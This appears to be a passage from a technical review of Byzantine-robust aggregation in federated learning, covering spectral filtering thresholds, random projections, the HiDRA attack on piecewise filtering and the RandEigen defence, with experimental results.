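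Acharya and colleagues prove this for all protocols in which every machine sends one message without seeing the others' messages. Their proof measures how many messages the adversary must change to make one distribution look like another. No aggregator can remove the extra √K in the corruption term here. It disappears when each machine can send 10 bits, which is enough to name one of 1,024 values.

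### Projecting the gradients to fewer dimensions

The server might try to limit the error by reducing the dimension of the vectors it receives. In *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026), the server multiplies every received vector by a random matrix that shortens it to k numbers. A distance-based rule such as Krum or the geometric median then uses the short vectors to assign a weight to each machine, and the server applies these weights to the original vectors.

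This works because m vectors span at most m dimensions, however large d is. A random projection nearly preserves all lengths within that span if

k ≥ (18/ε²)(m + 2 log(2T/δ)),

where ε is now the permitted relative error in squared length and T the number of rounds. The projection increases the bound on the squared aggregation error by a factor of (1 + ε)/(1 − ε). For the 50 machines, 100 rounds and k = 4,096 of the experiments, with δ = 0.1, ε is 0.54 and the factor is 3.3. The theorem gives no guarantee for k = 1,024, though accuracy in the experiments hardly changes.

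The method saves computing time but doesn't remove √d from the error. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, with 10% of the machines sending Gaussian noise, it reduces Krum's time from 7.9 seconds to 0.07, while accuracy falls from 67.5% to 67.2%. The √d remains because preserving distances also preserves the noise. Zuo and colleagues prove a bound on the squared aggregation error that is proportional to αV², which equals αdσ² when the noise has variance σ² in every coordinate.

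Their convergence theorem also includes a term of 2V² in its bound on the squared gradient length, even when every machine is honest and all draw data from the same population. This term does not shrink with more machines or more rounds. When each honest machine averages 1,000 points, as in the running example, the term allows a gradient of length 4.5, fourteen times the sampling term.

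## Experiments and the cost of computing robust averages

In synthetic tests, where the experimenters know the true mean, a properly tuned spectral filter has nearly the same error as the average of the honest inputs, while the geometric median and other simple aggregators become less accurate as the dimension d grows. Results from training neural networks are harder to interpret. The usual implementation of the filter is too slow to run on a whole network, so experimenters split the parameters into pieces, which can bring a dimension factor back into the error. Faster methods have existed in theory since 2018.

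### Synthetic tests with a known mean

*Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* compares aggregators on Gaussian vectors with variance 1 in every coordinate, after replacing a tenth of them (α = 0.1) with false ones. Each vector represents one machine's message, so σ/√n is 1. The dimension d ranges from 100 to 400, and the number of vectors is m = 10d/α² = 1,000d. Because m grows in proportion to d, the average of the honest vectors has the same error, 0.033, at every d, so any growth in an aggregator's error must come from the corruption.

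The false vectors are hard to spot individually because most of their entries lie zero or one standard deviation below the true mean. Together, they still shift the plain average by about 0.8 at d = 100 and 1.5 at d = 400. In the tests, the errors of the plain average, the geometric median and two simple outlier-removal methods all grow with d, as the theory predicts. The filter's error is almost identical to that of the honest average, and the method by Lai, Rao and Vempala has the second-lowest error. Since √d only doubles between d = 100 and d = 400, the test can't establish that the exponent is exactly one half.

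The filter needed tuning to achieve this result. A naive implementation often removed no false vectors, because many of its steps were too conservative. The improved version can search for a cut-off that removes between α/2 and 3α/2 of the vectors, but this requires the server to know α.

Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, study the case more relevant to neural networks, where the number of parameters is close to or greater than the number of vectors. Their default is 500 vectors in 500 dimensions with α = 0.1. On clean Gaussian data, no method noticeably beats the plain average, and with m fixed at 500 the error grows roughly like √d, as expected from the sampling term.

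This makes their curves against d easy to misread. With m fixed, the honest average has an error of √(d/450), or 0.047√d, and an attack can shift the coordinate-wise median by 0.14√d, so both curves grow as √d and differ only by a constant factor. Varying m at fixed d separates them better. With about 5,000 vectors in 500 dimensions, the honest average has an error of only 0.33. In one test, the false vectors form a tight cluster at the same distance from the mean as the honest ones, which shifts the plain average by 2.2 regardless of the number of vectors. The filter nearly matches the honest average in this test. The coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median all do much worse, even with plenty of data, and at high α they seem to do worse than the plain average.

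Median of means, which takes the coordinate-wise median of ten group averages, comes surprisingly close to the honest average in this test. If the false vectors were spread at random over the ten groups, each group of 50 would contain about five of them, and every group average would shift about as much as the overall average. The result would make sense if the false vectors were stored next to each other and filled a single group, because one bad group average has little effect on the median.

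### When the filter's threshold is too low

The original filters fail badly in these tests. The table gives errors for one simple kind of corruption in 500 dimensions, and running times on a laptop. *Quantum entropy scoring* is a variant of the filter that scores each vector along many directions at once instead of only the top one.

| Method | Error, m = 500 | Error, m = 200 | Seconds, m = 500 |
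|---|---|---|---|
| Honest average (calculated) | 1.05 | 1.67 | – |
| Plain average | 2.47 | 2.74 | 0.0002 |
| Filter, original threshold | 13.5 | 17.1 | 0.48 |
| Filter, corrected threshold | 1.07 | 1.69 | 0.20 |
| Quantum entropy scoring, original threshold | 20.8 | 20.9 | 2.7 |
| Quantum entropy scoring, corrected threshold | 1.04 | 1.70 | 0.71 |
| Lai, Rao and Vempala | 1.14 | 1.76 | 0.81 |
| Semidefinite programming, corrected threshold | 1.17 | 1.67 | 1,183 |

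The original threshold is 1 + 3α log(1/α), or 1.69. But with as many parameters as vectors, the largest sample variance is about 4 even when all the data is honest. The variance therefore stays above the threshold, and the filter keeps removing vectors until hardly any remain. A single honest vector has an error of √500 = 22.4, so an error of 20.8 is what we would expect from averaging one or two vectors.

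Anderson and Phillips replace the threshold with

(1 + √(d/m) + 10/√m)²,

which is 6.0 here. This is the correction for small samples that the theory of spectral filtering calls for, and it brings the error back to that of the honest average.

That match depends on the attack, though. A higher threshold lets an adversary do more damage undetected, and none of the attacks in the study was designed to exploit this. By a rough calculation, a cluster of false vectors about 7 from the mean, instead of 22, would stay just under the threshold of 6.0. It would shift the average by about 0.7 and raise the total error from 1.05 to about 1.2. That increase is modest, and far smaller than an attack can cause with the coordinate-wise median.

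### Data that are not Gaussian

Robust averaging is harder on real data. Anderson and Phillips used four language models to compute vectors, with 384 to 768 dimensions, for the word "field" in 400 sentences where it means farmland. They then replaced some of these vectors with vectors for "field" as an area of study. The ordinary filter failed badly on all four models, even with the corrected threshold. Quantum entropy scoring nearly matched the honest average, but only with an extra rule that stops it once it has removed a fraction 2α of the vectors. It also did well on 2,048-dimensional vectors for pictures of cats, corrupted with vectors for pictures of dogs.

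The ordinary filter probably failed because it needs the covariance of the honest data. In these tests it had only an estimate of the total variance, spread evenly over all directions. When the real variance is concentrated in a few directions, honest data exceed the threshold, much as they do in a small sample.

Several robust methods also consistently beat the honest average on a heavy-tailed distribution (a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom), because the plain average handles such data poorly. But on a mixture of three Gaussian clusters, the filter got much worse as α rose, possibly because it removed an entire honest cluster.

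*Being Robust* gives an example of a filter removing data from honest minorities. In a genetic dataset of 1,387 Europeans with added false points, the filter removed most of the false points but also the data of some real people, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the dataset were from Turkey. A federated server faces the same risk when its hospitals treat different populations.

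### Training tests on images

Yin and colleagues tested the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean on MNIST, dividing its 60,000 training images equally among the machines. In the gradient descent tests, the Byzantine machines replaced every label y with 9 − y and then correctly computed their gradients from the altered labels, so their messages had moderate values. In a third test, each machine trained its own model and sent it once, and the Byzantine machines used random labels.

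| Test accuracy (%) | Machines (Byzantine) | Average, no attack | Average, attacked | Median, attacked | Trimmed mean, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 40 (2) | 88.0 | 76.8 | 87.2 | 86.9 |
| Convolutional network | 10 (1) | 94.3 | 77.3 | 87.4 | 90.7 |
| Logistic regression, one round | 10 (1) | 91.8 | 83.7 | 89.0 | not tested |

Both robust aggregators clearly help. The median loses only 0.8 points on logistic regression but 6.9 on the convolutional network, a more complicated model. The larger loss may not be due to the dimension, because the number of machines, the fraction of Byzantine machines and the amount of data behind each gradient changed too. There was also no run of the median without an attack, so some of the 6.9 points may come from using a median with ten machines rather than from the attack.

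The tests also fall far outside the conditions of the median theorem, which requires several times more machines than parameters. Logistic regression on MNIST has 7,850 parameters, and the experiment used 40 machines. Its good result is therefore evidence that the median can work where the theorem gives no guarantee, but not evidence about whether the theorem's rate is tight.

Zhu and colleagues ran a harder comparison with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. They trained convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, and each client trained on its own data for five passes before replying. Under several published attacks, filtering and the related no-regret method performed consistently well, while every other aggregator failed at least once. The trimmed mean failed under two attacks and the median under one.

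The versions with random buckets have the best proven rate but did worse than the basic ones. Zhu and colleagues suspect that lower breakdown points are the cause, which is plausible because even buckets of two could raise the corrupted share from 20% to 40%. The experimenters set the noise level by hand, to 10⁻⁵ for most attacks and to 10⁻⁴ for one that starts from an already trained model.

None of these training tests measures how the error depends on d. The theory bounds the distance to w* under the worst possible attack, while the tests measure classification accuracy under a few published attacks. An aggregator can do well against all of these attacks and still have a large worst-case error. Accuracy can also stay the same when the parameters change a lot, because it depends only on which label the classifier ranks first.

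Testing a larger network wouldn't fix this, because a different network has a different loss surface and different gradient noise, so the curvature λ, the smoothness L and the covariance Σ all change along with d. Isolating d requires controlling the noise, as the synthetic tests and Liu and colleagues' regression tests do.

### Filtering in pieces

Zhu and colleagues tested a slightly different filter from the one in their theorems. They split each layer of the network into pieces of 1,000 parameters and filtered each piece separately, because finding the largest variance over the whole model took too much computation.

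The obvious way to find the direction of greatest variance is to compute the full covariance matrix and then its leading eigenvector. For d = 10⁶ parameters, the matrix has 10¹² entries, which take up about four terabytes at four bytes each, and computing the eigenvector exactly takes on the order of d³ = 10¹⁸ operations. Splitting the parameters into 1,000 pieces of 1,000 reduces this to about 10⁹ operations per piece and 10¹² in total, a million times fewer.

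However, the adversary can now attack every piece at once. The squared errors of the pieces add up, as those of separate coordinates do, so an error of e in each of K pieces gives a total error of √K · e. With 1,000 pieces, this is a factor of about 32. If each piece were a single parameter, the method would be coordinate-wise and the factor would be √d = 1,000, so cutting into larger pieces is a compromise between a coordinate-wise method and the full filter. Zhu and colleagues say that cutting into pieces increases the amount of data needed by a factor of √K. By this calculation, it is the error that grows by √K, and undoing that would take K times as many data points per machine.

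The penalty does not always show up in full. With few machines, even the full filter needs a high threshold, and smaller pieces allow a lower one. For noise that is equal in every direction, the shift the adversary can hide from a piecewise filter is of order

√α · (σ√(K/n) + σ√(d/N)).

Only the first part grows with the number of pieces. It exceeds the sampling term when the number of Byzantine machines, αm, is larger than the number of parameters in a piece, which is 1,000 for Zhu and colleagues. In the running example (d = 10,000, m = 100, n = 1,000, α = 0.1, σ = 1), cutting the parameters into ten pieces raises the hidden shift only from 0.12 to 0.14. With a million machines, it raises the shift from 0.01 to 0.03, nearly the full factor of √10.

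In *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023) present HiDRA, an attack that exploits piecewise filtering by causing a nearly maximal error in every piece. They prove that the total error is then of order √(αd) times the honest standard deviation, the same order as for the simple aggregators. With α = 0.2, HiDRA reduced accuracy in several cases from over 80% to below 10%, while earlier attacks in the same setting reduced it by less than 5%.

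Such an attack can ruin training even when the error it causes is no larger than the sampling error. In high dimensions, sampling error is nearly perpendicular to the true gradient, so a step with a lot of sampling error still makes some progress. The adversary, however, can point its entire error against the gradient in every round.

### Is the computing cost unavoidable?

Choudhary and colleagues call the computational bottleneck "fundamental". They show that, for a certain class of inputs, a fast aggregator with a dimension-free guarantee could be used to quickly approximate the direction of largest variance. The best algorithms they know for finding that direction exactly take on the order of d³ operations, so they conclude that practical, provable defences remain an open problem.

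The reduction shows that one problem is about as hard as the other, but not that either is hard. Finding an approximate top direction takes fairly little computation. According to a footnote in the same paper, approximate methods take on the order of m²d operations, which for 100 machines and a million parameters is 10¹⁰ instead of 10¹⁸.

Standard linear algebra gives the exact top-variance direction with the same amount of computation. The server subtracts the average from each of the m vectors and makes the results the columns of a d × m matrix A. The covariance matrix AAᵀ/m is d × d. The m × m matrix AᵀA/m has the same non-zero eigenvalues, and if a is its leading eigenvector, then Aa points in the top-variance direction. With 100 machines, the server handles no matrix larger than 100 × 100, apart from the vectors themselves. It can also reuse the inner products in AᵀA in every later pass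 of the filter.

With many machines, *power iteration* takes less computation. The server starts with a random direction v, replaces it with A(Aᵀv), rescales it to length one and repeats. Each step takes about 2md multiplications, twice the number of entries in the messages, and doesn't form the covariance matrix. The number of steps depends on how far the largest variance exceeds the others, but a filter doesn't need a very precise direction.

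Complete algorithms with proofs also existed before Choudhary and colleagues made their claim. Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time*, gave one that runs in time of order md, up to logarithmic factors and a power of 1/α, with error that is optimal up to constant factors. Earlier methods with comparable guarantees needed about md² operations for constant α. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a second method with running time of order md, built on the filter itself. Zhu and colleagues mention that such techniques could speed up their protocols without worsening the statistical rate, but they didn't use them in their experiments.

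HiDRA exposes a weakness in the versions people were running, but the weakness comes from an avoidable shortcut. The shortcut seems unnecessary with a hundred clients.

### RandEigen

*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) presents RandEigen, which does not split vectors into pieces or need to know σ. It changes the filter that removes vectors at random in two ways. First, to save time, the server uses a random projection to shorten each vector from d numbers to k = 100 · log d, then looks for the top-variance direction by power iteration on the shortened vectors. Second, instead of using a threshold, the server stops filtering when the largest variance barely changes from one pass to the next, when too few vectors remain, or after 2αm passes. It then averages the remaining vectors at their original length.

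RandEigen's total running time is of order md, up to logarithmic factors. The 2018 algorithm already combined such a speed with a near-optimal error bound, although Lee and colleagues call RandEigen the first aggregator to do so. RandEigen's practical advantage is that it needs no threshold, but it still needs α.

Its guarantee is weaker than "near-optimal" suggests. For α below 1/12, Lee and colleagues bound the expected error by

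√20 · (2/α + 2)

times the honest vectors' largest standard deviation. There is no d in the factor, but it grows as α shrinks, from 116 at α = 1/12 to 903 at α = 0.01. The error of the ordinary filter falls like √α. In a problem with 10,000 parameters and equal noise, a single honest vector is only 100 standard deviations from the mean, so the bound of 116 would be worse than picking one honest machine at random.

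Another problem is that the random projection squeezes the honest noise from d directions into k, because it roughly preserves the length of every vector. If the noise was equal in every direction, its variance per direction becomes d/k times as large, so a false vector must lie about √(d/k) times further out to stand out as much as before. With a million parameters, k is about 1,400 and the factor is 27, only slightly better than the factor of 32 from cutting the model into 1,000 pieces.

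The dimension-free bound appears to hold for the version without projection, but not in general for the fast version with it. Lee and colleagues argue that the projection leaves removal probabilities nearly unchanged, but their proof covers only a vector's component along the top direction. The algorithm projects the whole vector, and the other components add noise. The problem is small when there are fewer machines than k, because the honest vectors already span only a few directions. With 100 clients and a network of about 262,000 parameters, as in the image tests, the projection increases the honest vectors' largest standard deviation by only about a quarter. Power iteration on the original vectors would avoid the problem.

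### RandEigen's speed and accuracy

Lee and colleagues found that RandEigen was about 15 times as fast as filtering with a full covariance matrix at 1,000 dimensions, and over 300 times as fast near 9,000. In the image tests without an attack, RandEigen took about 2.5 seconds per round, compared with 38 seconds for filtering in pieces of 1,000 dimensions and less than 0.01 seconds for plain averaging.

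They also timed training with larger pieces, and a step took about 35 seconds with pieces of 1,000 parameters and 263 seconds with pieces of 5,000. This fivefold increase in size made a step take 7.5 times as long, well below the factor of 25 that theory predicts, and would reduce the √K penalty by a factor of 2.2.

The times for their language model are harder to explain. BERT has about 500 times as many parameters as the image network and the test used a fifth as many clients, so filtering should have taken about a hundred times as long, but it took the same 38 seconds. Perhaps the server aggregated only a small part of the model. Either way, these figures are weak evidence of how the running time grows with d.

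Lee and colleagues tested RandEigen against ten attacks by their own count, including three on centralised training or adapted from attacks on finished models. With 20% malicious clients, it did about as well as piecewise filtering against most of the older attacks. HiDRA is where they differ:

| Test accuracy (%) | RandEigen, no attack | RandEigen, HiDRA | Piecewise filtering, HiDRA | Plain average, HiDRA |
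|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.5 | 93.4 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 81.1 | 76.8 | 10.1 | 8.8 |
| Sentiment analysis with BERT | 92.5 | 92.7 | 43.7 | 44.8 |

Random guessing would achieve 10% accuracy on the image tasks. RandEigen also reduced the success rate of two attacks on centralised training from 87% and 93% to below 5%. It kept working with up to a third of the clients malicious, four times the limit in its theorem. At α = 0.2, its safeguard against removing too many vectors no longer works, because it applies only when fewer than (1 − 5α)m vectors remain, and (1 − 5α)m is then zero.

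RandEigen may do well against HiDRA because it doesn't work in pieces, because it has no fixed threshold, or both. The comparison doesn't include a full-length filter with a threshold, which would have helped to separate the two causes. Lee and colleagues say that HiDRA overfits to the sharp thresholds of the older defences. The tests didn't include an attack designed for RandEigen's own stopping rule, and Lee and colleagues leave open whether an attack could succeed through small errors that add up over many rounds.
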